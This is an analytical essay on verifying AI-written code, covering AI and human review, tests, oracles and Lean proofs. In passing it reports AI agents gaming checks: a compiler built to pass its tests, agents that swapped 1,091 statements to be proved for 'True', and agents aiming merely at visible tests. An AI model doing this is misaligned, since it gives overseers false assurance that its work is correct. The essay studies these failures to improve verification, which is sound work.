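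Song's test with planted errors comes closest to a direct estimate for review. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, given the same instructions, found 64. The two models found 35 of the same errors and missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54. These counts give a c of about 0.31. GPT-5.4 caught 31% of the errors Claude missed, compared with 43% of all the errors.

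One review each from Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't significant. The improvement over Claude alone may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, as Claude was in Xiang and colleagues' study, rather than from mixing models. The 56.7% is also the best result of several possible pairings; the lowest was 44.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from another company, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

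An outside model can also introduce its own errors. Song attributed 187 of the false alarms from the other companies' models to the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool connected with the writer's model didn't exist.

The estimates of c run from about 0.3 to 0.5, so a second AI reviewer probably delivers between 50% and 70% of the benefit that an independent one would. That is often worth paying for, given how little an AI review costs. Three reviewers that each miss a fifth of the faults would together miss under 1% if their misses were independent, but these estimates suggest they are not. With a correlation of 0.4, two such reviewers would miss 10.4% of the faults, compared with 4% if they were independent. If Chen's results carry over to review, a third would help less than the pairwise figure suggests.

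Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than two separate opinions would be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to science questions with high confidence. The test was small, with only 46 questions in common.

### Retrying until a check passes

A coding agent can also use a checker to choose among its own attempts, writing a program, testing it, and starting again if it fails. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues studied the limits of this method when the checker is imperfect. Suppose an agent writes a correct program 40% of the time. Every correct program passes its tests, but so do a tenth of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, 40 correct programs and six wrong ones pass. A program that passes therefore has a 40 in 46 (87%) chance of being correct, however many times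 the agent retries.

The limit is much lower on tasks that are hard for the agent. If only 5% of attempts are correct, the same tests accept five correct programs for every 9.5 wrong ones, so an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. More computing raises the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

Agents that write better code have made this problem less serious but haven't removed it. If 90% of attempts are correct, 99% of the accepted programs are correct even with the same weak tests. But an agent with a high average success rate can still have particular tasks it almost never gets right. On those tasks, repeated retries are more likely to produce a wrong program that the tests happen to accept than a correct one.

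### What running the code adds

Running the code lowers the damage rate without requiring the reviewer to have better judgement. The reviewers in Xiang's experiment could read the code but not run it. With a test suite, they could have kept the original program whenever the rewrite failed a test that the original passed. Codex fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13. If tests had exposed ten of the 13 breakages, the review would have fixed as many programs as it broke, and if they had exposed 11, it would have fixed one more than it broke.

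Running the program also provides evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Two models may both accept the condition "greater than 50", but a test will still show that the program charges €5 on a €50 order. An execution result, like a computer-checked proof, can catch a mistake that every reviewer misses. This advantage shrinks if the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. CodeRabbit cites an analysis in which AI-written code passed 9 to 17 percentage points more often when models from the same family tested it than when the testing was independent. CodeRabbit has an interest in that conclusion, but the result is what we would expect if related models share assumptions.

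The number of tests matters too. The 200 tests that Ron and colleagues used to screen programs removed those that crashed or gave plainly wrong output, but 21 of the 48 programs that passed still contained faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. With 10,000 tests, the chance rises to about 98%. Computers can easily generate and run that many tests.

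The hard part is knowing the correct outputs, which Ron and colleagues got from a reference program. Most new software has no reference program, but an agent can write several versions and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. Each difference proves that at least one version is wrong, without anyone working out the correct output in advance. But this method would probably find nothing in the pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

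## How well people verify AI-written code

Requiring a person to check an agent's work makes sense only if that person finds faults the agents and tests missed. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from when people also wrote the code.

### What reviewers find in one another's code

Bacchelli and Bird sorted code review comments at Microsoft and found that few concerned defects. Of the 78 that did, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong expression in an "if" condition, six were about high-level problems, and five were about security. The shop's "greater than 50" is a small logic error, so a colleague has a fair chance of noticing it. The basket page that still shows a €5 charge is harder to notice because it isn't in the diff. One senior developer described many reviews in which someone had commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

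*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), which also drew on Microsoft's records, reported that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that these figures don't measure how many defects reviewers detect. If a reviewer finds all three defects in a change and also makes 17 suggestions about names and layout, only 15% of the comments concern defects even though recall is 100%.

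Czerwonka and colleagues have stronger evidence that reviewers are more useful when they know the code. When reviewers had never seen a part of the program, the programmers who wrote the change found only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By a reviewer's third look at the same part, the figure was 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. Comments were also less useful when a change touched 20 or more files.

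A team cares more about whether review reduces faults in the released program. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases across three large open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK). For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. After adjusting for factors such as the component's size and earlier defects, they found that the share of changes that had been reviewed helped to explain the count in two of the four releases.

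In the raw counts, full review was not a reliable protection against defects. In Qt 5.1.0, 11% of the fully reviewed components had a defect after release, compared with 35% of the others. In Qt 5.0.0 the figures were much closer, at 18% and 23%. In ITK the fully reviewed components did worse, as 16% had defects compared with 4% of the rest, perhaps because the busiest components attract both more review and more faults.

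How people reviewed code seems to have mattered more consistently. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes accepted without discussion had more defects in all three releases that McIntosh and colleagues could test. In Qt 5.0.0, their model predicted five extra defects in a component where authors had approved at least 84% of their own changes. *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a longer version of the study, also linked reviewers' expertise to quality. These findings suggest that requiring approval achieves little if the reviewer has nothing to say about the code. They don't prove that discussion prevents defects, since a neglected component may get both careless code and careless review.

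### How much a person can read in a day

Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the main code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 of those reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines, and the article gives 400 as the absolute maximum. It recommends reading no faster than 400–500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It says that anyone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

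These limits are rough. Smart Bear, which made the review software that Cisco used, also analysed the results. According to mikeconley.ca, the analysts took their defect counts from the discussions in 300 of the reviews, and counted as defects any edits that wouldn't have happened without the review, including tidying. Large changes may also have contained fewer faults per line to begin with.

Other sources recommend going slower. McIntosh and colleagues treated anything above 200 lines an hour as hasty. They based this on Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), which analysed review speed and defect removal in sets of 371 and 246 programs. Formal inspection meetings are slower still, at 90–125 statements an hour according to *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide.

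A team of five developers might have agents that produce 5,000 lines a day. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend an average of six hours a week on review, so the team has about six hours of review time a day. The table treats one statement as one line.

| Reading speed | Hours needed to read 5,000 lines | Share the team can read in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lines an hour (Cisco's upper limit) | 10 | 60% |
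| 400 lines an hour | 12.5 | 48% |
| 200 lines an hour | 25 | 24% |
| 125 lines an hour (inspection meeting) | 40 | 15% |

At 200 lines an hour, each developer would have to read for five hours a day, in at least four sittings. A full formal inspection isn't feasible. According to the same lecture slide, inspecting 500 statements takes an estimated 40 person-hours, including the time several people spend preparing for the meeting and attending it. At that rate, 5,000 lines would take 50 people an eight-hour day.

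The team could spend more than six hours a day on review, since its members no longer write much code. Some of the 5,000 lines will also be tests or documentation that need less attention. But the agents' output can double again next year without people reading any faster. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work, to read the million-line product that OpenAI's engineers built with Codex once.

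### How people treat agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same GitHub projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But among pull requests that had any review, people were the only reviewers for 8% of the agent-written ones, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

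Instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on human-written ones. Not counting instructions to agents and automatic build tools, agents' pull requests received about 0.43 human comments each, compared with about 0.74 for human-written ones.

This may not mean that people scrutinize the code less closely. Someone who reads a change closely, finds a fault and tells the agent to fix it has verified the work, but the comment is counted as an instruction. Many of the remaining comments contain only "thanks" or "LGTM". The researchers also didn't adjust for the size of the changes, and they had to count silent approvals as no review.

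*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) examined duplicated code, which reviewers might be overlooking. Agents often write a new function when the program already has one that does the same job. This duplication is hard to detect automatically because the two functions can differ in names and structure. The researchers therefore used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers representing what it does. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity score. The average was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

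Huang and colleagues then used a program to classify the emotions in review comments from a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's changes more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. They suggest that agents' code looks so plausible that reviewers become less careful and don't check for duplication.

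That explanation is possible, but they didn't test it. A comment's tone is a poor measure of how carefully someone read the code, and few people get angry with a program. If a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes are instructions like "fix the failing test", that alone would make the comments more neutral. The duplication result is more useful, although it comes from 617 pull requests in a single project, crewAI. To catch duplication, reviewers have to search the rest of the program for an existing function that does the same job, which agents can do much faster than people.

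### What an AI label changes

Counts from GitHub can't separate the effect of knowing that an agent wrote the code from differences in the code itself. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only human-written code and falsely labelling some of it as AI-written. They took Python files from two popular projects, in versions older than ChatGPT and Copilot, and planted faults in them. The labels named a fictional AI tool and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each of the labelled passages carried its label for some participants and not for others.

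The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years of experience. Each reviewed four files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers measured how long participants' eyes rested on each passage, which indicates how long they spent taking it in. They also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, because longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading.

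People looked longer at passages labeled as AI-written. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line function, but made little difference for very short passages. The length of people's eye jumps didn't change, even though many said in interviews that they had read the AI code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label led people to spend more time on the code but not to read it more thoroughly.

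The paper's conclusion may understate the importance of the extra time participants spent. The paper cites earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But the experiment deliberately did not score whether participants found the planted faults, so it can't show whether the extra seconds helped. It does show that people who believe an AI wrote the code don't automatically accept it, at least when a researcher is watching and there is no pressing deadline.

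The interviews showed that 12 of the 32 participants looked for different things in the labelled code, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. One test manager thought AI made fewer logical errors than people but more quality problems, and paid the labelled code little attention unless there was time to spare. A software developer believed the opposite and spent about two minutes checking the logic of a single passage. A reviewer who is wrong about the weaknesses of current models risks checking for the wrong faults. Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label, and some of them compared it with the code to check that the code did what somebody had asked for. That comparison could expose the €50 fault, and giving reviewers the prompt takes almost no work because the agent already has it.

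Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of these, 96% said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it. Sonar called this a "verification gap" in a press release (2026).

The wording of the questions makes the gap look wider than it is. The 96% includes everyone who didn't "completely agree" that they trust the code, even people who somewhat trust it. Only respondents who "completely agree" that they always check are in the 48%, which leaves out people who check nearly everything. Many respondents also use AI for prototypes, where skipping the check can be sensible. Sonar sells the kind of verification that the survey finds lacking, and its report ends with a chapter promoting its product, SonarQube.

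Some of the other answers are harder to dismiss. Of the developers, 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27% said it takes less. And 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Agents have improved a lot since October 2025, so fewer developers might agree today. But checking wouldn't necessarily be easier, because it's harder to stay alert for rarer faults.

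### Automation bias

Psychologists demonstrated automation bias in simulated flying tasks, where people had an automatic aid that was usually right. Participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it. People who did the same monitoring without the aid performed better. In code review, the equivalent errors are missing a fault because the AI reviewer didn't mention it, and accepting a fix because an agent explained it well.

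The bias comes partly from how rarely reviewers find serious faults, not just from laziness. Suppose one in 50 of an agent's changes contains a serious fault. A person who reviews 20 changes a day will then see one about every two and a half days. If the agent improves until only one change in 500 has a serious fault, the reviewer will see one about every 25 working days. In the five weeks between faults, careful reading leads to the same approvals as careless reading, so the reviewer gets no reward for the extra care.

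The size of this effect on programmers is much less certain. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) recounts an example from Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, who asked students to fix a security vulnerability in an AI agent. The coding assistant proposed a two-phase confirmation procedure that sounded robust but was completely broken. About 80% of the students lost marks because, as Kästner put it, "they just believed what the agent did".

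This is an anecdote about one assignment, with no comparison group. Students may have accepted the fix because they knew too little about security to see what was wrong with it, in which case they might also have failed without AI. Experienced engineers would probably have done better, though the engineer at Trail of Bits, who knew the code well, found Claude's wrong diagnosis of the Vendetect crash plausible.

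Several findings suggest instead that people are wary of AI-written code. Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes, Iannone and colleagues found signs of a preference for patches labelled as human, and Khojah's participants slowed down. But knowing that a machine wrote some code is different from seeing that an AI reviewer has approved it. Khojah's participants had no AI review and no tests to run. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and colleagues, cited in Khojah's paper, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch came from a machine. On a real team, an agent's change usually arrives with passing tests, a confident summary and an AI reviewer's approval, which is when automation bias should be strongest.

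### How much a person adds to an AI reviewer

None of this research compares people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same faults, so it can't settle how much a human check adds. The answer depends partly on how well people search after an AI review. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 70 of 100 faults and a person working alone would find 50. If the person still searches as hard and is just as good at finding the faults the AI missed, they will find 15 of the remaining 30, for a total of 85.

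If having the AI's report makes the person search half as well, they find only seven or eight of the remaining 30 faults. If they also wrongly dismiss a tenth of the AI's correct reports, they lose seven. The total is then about 70, the same as for the AI alone, after several hours of a developer's work. The developer may still have helped by discarding false alarms.

These numbers are invented, and both outcomes are plausible. A proper trial would give each of the three groups the same changes, with known faults, and count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent. It should use people who know the program, since Czerwonka's figures suggest that testing people new to the code would make human reviewers look much worse than they are. It should also include a group with a second AI reviewer in place of the person. Monperrus's proposal depends on that comparison, and a person who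 finds five faults the first AI missed is worth less if a second AI would find nine such faults for a few dollars.

Until someone runs such a trial, the case for a human check depends on weaker evidence that people notice different things than models do. Crupi and colleagues found little overlap between human comments and ChatGPT's, but they used an old model and the comments were mostly about style. The test of Sashiko on kernel bugs doesn't add to this evidence, because it measured only what a model adds to human review.

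### Smaller changes and better tools

People who want to keep human review can answer that weak results are a reason to improve it. A reviewer who has to read 3,000 unfamiliar lines with no explanation can't be expected to do good work. Most of the conditions for good review are known. The change should be small, and the reviewer should know that part of the program, have time to read the change, and have someone to discuss it with. Agents can help keep changes small by splitting up their work.

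In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues asked 17 practitioners what makes large AI-written changes hard to review. The practitioners listed 64 difficulties, grouped them and voted on which groups were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes. The researchers argue that an agent presents its guesses and its routine code with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell where to look and end up reading every line.

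Seven of the participants returned to sketch a better tool. In their design, the reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, including a guided explanation of why the agent did what it did. The tool then shows one file at a time. It marks lines as riskier if they have rarely changed in the project's history, and shows the verdict of an AI "judge" as traffic lights. Finally, it splits the change into "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests, and links each chunk to the part of the prompt it came from.

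Heander and colleagues showed practitioners an animated demonstration of the tool and received 97 responses, but discarded 54 because language models had apparently written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce the effort of reviewing and 72% said they would use it. The chunks were the most popular part. But the respondents had only watched a video, about a third of them had taken part in the earlier workshops, and nobody measured whether reviewers found more faults. JetBrains, which sells programming tools and a coding agent, helped to fund and write the research.

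Parts of the design could make automation bias worse. The AI judge's approval gives the reviewer a reason not to look closely, and the judge may have missed the same fault as the agent that wrote the code. Heander and colleagues recognise that the judge is as opaque as the agent, and want the tool to present its verdicts as probabilities. The guided explanation carries a similar risk. In the Cisco reviews, reviewers found hardly any defects when authors had added notes to guide them. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had stopped the reviewers from thinking for themselves. A sample of 300 reviews supported the first explanation. That is reassuring about human authors, but an agent can write a fluent explanation of code that doesn't work, as Kästner's students discovered.

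Smaller changes don't solve the volume problem either. The team's 5,000 lines a day still take 25 hours to read at 200 lines an hour, whether they arrive in two pull requests or fifty. Splitting them up helps people find more faults in the code they read, but also makes it easier to skip the rest. Getting agents to reuse existing functions would reduce the total, but probably not by three-quarters.

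A team with six hours a day for review must therefore either skim all the code at more than 800 lines an hour, well above the limit from the Cisco reviews, or read about a quarter of it properly and leave the rest to agents and tests. If serious faults were spread evenly and careful readers caught half of those in the code they read, a team that read a random quarter would catch only an eighth of the total. If the team could pick out a quarter that contained 80% of the serious faults, it would catch 40% in the same six hours. Much of the value of human review then depends on how well people or models can predict where the serious faults are before anyone reads the code.

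## Whether tests and proofs can replace a reader

A team that can properly read only a quarter of its agents' code needs another way to check the rest. Automated tests are unaffected by fatigue or by how convincing an agent's explanation sounds. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification, also covers inputs that nobody thought to test. Many people who trust neither an AI reviewer's opinion nor a tired colleague's reading would rely on these methods instead.

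### Changes that pass their tests

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how often software maintainers would accept agent-written changes that had passed automated tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that people had screened for unfair tests. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 changes written by five models. METR didn't tell them whether a change came from a person or an AI.

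Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests missed. Others worked but were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and ordinary tests can't detect that. As the Claude models in the sample improved, many changes that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality.

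Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had to judge the changes without the projects' usual automatic checks.

The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's are much better at programming. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with them. METR found some sign that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't significant among models that led the field when they came out.

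### Tests that reject correct work

Newer measurements rely on tests alone. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Codex agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers reviewed them separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

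Some tests were too strict. Suppose the shop's owner asks for free delivery. If a hidden test requires a function named `free_delivery`, an agent that writes the correct rule under another name fails. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete work through. The engineers considered weak coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so agents may overestimate how thorough tests are.

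If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and in other cases the models may have guessed what an unfair test required.

These weaknesses are common outside benchmarks too. The tests came from real projects, whose developers wrote them to confirm a particular change and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution. An agent that can see the tests can also aim merely to pass them, which is why StrongDM hid its scenarios from the agents writing the code.

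### An existing program as the oracle

Tests do much better when a program that already works can supply the right answer for any input. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described such a project at Anthropic in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. They took two weeks, and no person directed their daily work. The compiler came to 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000.

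Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He found that the checks had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. When a test suite contained hundreds of separate failures, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

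The agents could make progress again once Carlini's test program used GCC, a long-established C compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the test program switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. Suppose the fault is in one of 100 files. If half of them are switched to GCC and the kernel then works, the fault is in that half. Seven rounds of halving are enough to find the file. Each agent could now look for a different bug, though some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those took an extra search.

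The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

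Chris Lattner, who has built compilers for much of his career, read the code. He thought that several design choices served to pass the tests and wouldn't work well beyond them, and the project's list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this (Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*). Carlini, who used to test the security of companies' products by breaking into them, wrote that he was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never verified themselves. Newer models would probably write a better compiler, but they would still have no feedback on programs unlike any in the tests.

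An oracle can be stricter when the aim is to recreate a program exactly. Someone rebuilding the lost source code of an old video game can compile each reconstructed function and compare the result with the original game, byte by byte. A perfect match shows that the two will behave identically, whoever or whatever wrote the new code, so nobody has to read it to check. The new code will also have every bug in the original. Like the shop's old program, the original game can't be used to check new features.

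### How a proof checks a program

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer. Lean is a programming language in which people and agents can write programs, and state and prove properties of those programs.

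The shop's delivery charge is simple enough to prove by hand. Suppose the program stores amounts in cents. The specification has two parts and applies to every possible total t:

- If t ≥ 5000, then charge(t) = 0.
- If t < 5000, then charge(t) = 500.

The programmer's code returns 0 when t is greater than 5000, and 500 otherwise. To prove that it meets the specification, an agent can divide all possible totals into three cases. The code correctly returns 500 for totals below 5000 and 0 for totals above it. At exactly 5000, the code returns 500 but the specification requires 0, so the agent would have to prove that 500 equals 0. Since it can't, it has to change the code. Once the condition is "at least 5000", only two cases remain, and both follow directly from the code.

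A small program, the proof checker, then checks that each step is valid. It doesn't matter how the agent found the proof. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. The shop's two tests covered totals of €30 and €80, while the proof covers every possible total.

People then need to trust the checker and the specification, but they don't need to read the code or the proof. This saves reading when a program does something complicated for a purpose that is easy to state, but not for this function, because its specification is as long as its code.

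### Proofs of the wrong property

Sorting a list is a standard example of an incomplete specification. An obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input is useless, but it can be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order.

Requiring a sorting program's output to be as long as its input doesn't help much, because the program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. The specification also has to require that every item appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Only a correctly sorted list meets both that condition and the one about order, although the specification would still allow the program to take a year to produce it.

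Gaps like this are harder to see in a real system. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 programs, each divided into several modules, for which agents must write both the code and the proofs. One example is a bank's ledger with a rule that a new account has a balance of zero. That rule alone permits a program that deletes every other account whenever it opens a new one. Ye and colleagues therefore tried to constrain each function with several rules that interact.

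Manual review of every specification still missed some mistakes. To find them, the benchmark let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the benchmark's reference program was wrong. This works only on specifications that are too strict or that contradict the reference program. A specification that is too weak makes the agent's job easier, so no failure alerts anyone to the mistake.

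In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe using agents to translate CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program requires. The proof was written in an older system, Rocq, and the agents translated the compiler, its specifications and its proofs into Lean. Everything compiled without errors, but the researchers' first audit found that the agents had replaced 1,091 of the statements to be proved with the single word "True", which needs almost no proof.

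Other agents found the 1,091 statements by comparing the translation with the original. That is a good result for AI review, but it depended on having an original. For a new program, the reviewers could have compared the code only with a request in ordinary language.

### The case for proving AI-written code

Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was that it cost too much. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of C. For most software, the bugs would cost less than such a proof.

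Kleppmann predicts that AI will make verification common, because language models are becoming good at writing proofs and a checker catches their mistakes. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have a human review it. People could eventually stop looking at the code, just as they don't look at the machine instructions a compiler produces.

He accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, since someone must check that the proved properties are the ones that matter. But he points out that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but most teams today write neither, so a formal specification is new work for them. It has to save effort by reducing reviewing and repairs.

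Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a program can be designed to pass any fixed set of tests, whereas a proof has to hold for every input. He cites Claude's C compiler, which he says contains values put there to pass its tests. He also describes an encryption library that passes its tests but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key by measuring the difference. The flaw is hard to see in the code, but trying to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would expose it. Somebody has to ask for that proof, because a specification that covers only the library's output would miss the leak.

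His most practical suggestion is to use a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one. Suppose the shop wants the cheapest combination of a customer's discount vouchers. A short program can try every combination, and a person can see that it is correct. An agent then writes a faster program and proves that the two always give the same answer. This is the same idea as using GCC as an oracle, except that the proof covers every order, not just the ones somebody ran.

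De Moura thinks specifications are more than a technical matter. He asks who should decide what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device, and argues that a public specification at least lets people examine the choice.

### What agents can prove, and what it costs

One of the first large examples was zlib, a very widely used compression library. De Moura reports that Claude converted it to Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. That requirement fits in one sentence, but the proof took 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer (2026). The theorem covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte, a limit that isn't in the one-sentence requirement. De Moura attributes the limit to how the AI built its proof and expects such artefacts to disappear.

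Small proofs have become very cheap. In July, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) described a decoder for Zstandard, another compression format. The decoder depends on a table, and several models could prove four properties of that table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished decoder was ten times slower than the standard one. The writer also wondered whether the cost of proofs would grow too quickly in larger systems.

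The benchmark results suggest that larger programs are harder to verify. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents verified 92.7% of 782 mostly small programs in Dafny, another language for verified software. Ye and colleagues' programs are larger, and the best agent in their August paper completed 27 of the 43. It proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. The agents did worst on properties that depend on several parts of a program, because they tended to work on each proof separately when they needed to build up intermediate results that several proofs could use. A change in one file could also break proofs in another.

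By November, Wang and colleagues had finished translating CompCert. One expert directed the agents for about six weeks. Of the expert's 1,071 messages and other interventions, 88.8% were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years. The agents had the advantage of starting from a finished compiler with finished proofs, but 4,908 separate proofs in six weeks is still remarkable.

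The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the verified compiler produce faster programs. It built 106 versions that passed every proof. Programs compiled with the version the researchers selected ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert on 29 small tests, and in 6.9% less time on ten larger ones, although part of that difference may have existed before the agent started. The agent could rewrite parts of the compiler repeatedly, and no person had to read the new code to know that it still translated programs correctly. This is the best evidence so far for Kleppmann's prediction. It also shows that the method needs a specification of correct behaviour that stays the same while the code changes.

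### Faults outside the proof

A verified program usually depends on code that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on the Lean version of zlib. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. Claude ran the program 105 million times on malformed inputs, a method called fuzzing.

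It found no memory faults in the verified code, an excellent result for a kind of software that has had such faults for decades. It did find two bugs elsewhere. In one, a 156-byte file whose stated data size was enormous made the program run out of memory and crash. No theorems covered the code that reads those files. The other bug was in the runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run, and a proof about zlib assumes that this code works.

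CompCert's proof has a similar limit. It doesn't cover the code that reads the programmer's text or the code that turns the result into a file a computer can run. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the translated compiler as well as proving it correct. They compared its intermediate results with the original's on more than 18,000 programs and found no differences. Breen and colleagues found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things, so a team with a proof still has good reason to run the program.

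### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

The largest AI product that people have accepted without reading it is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. One person reading 500 lines an hour, the upper limit from the Cisco reviews, would need about 17 years of full-time work to finish it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

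The volunteers checked four things, following a list in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the proof.

They began with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Getting the statement right takes a person who understands the subject, because a small slip can change the meaning. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

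Next, dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers, then used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files was exactly the one in Mathlib rather than a similar one with the same name.

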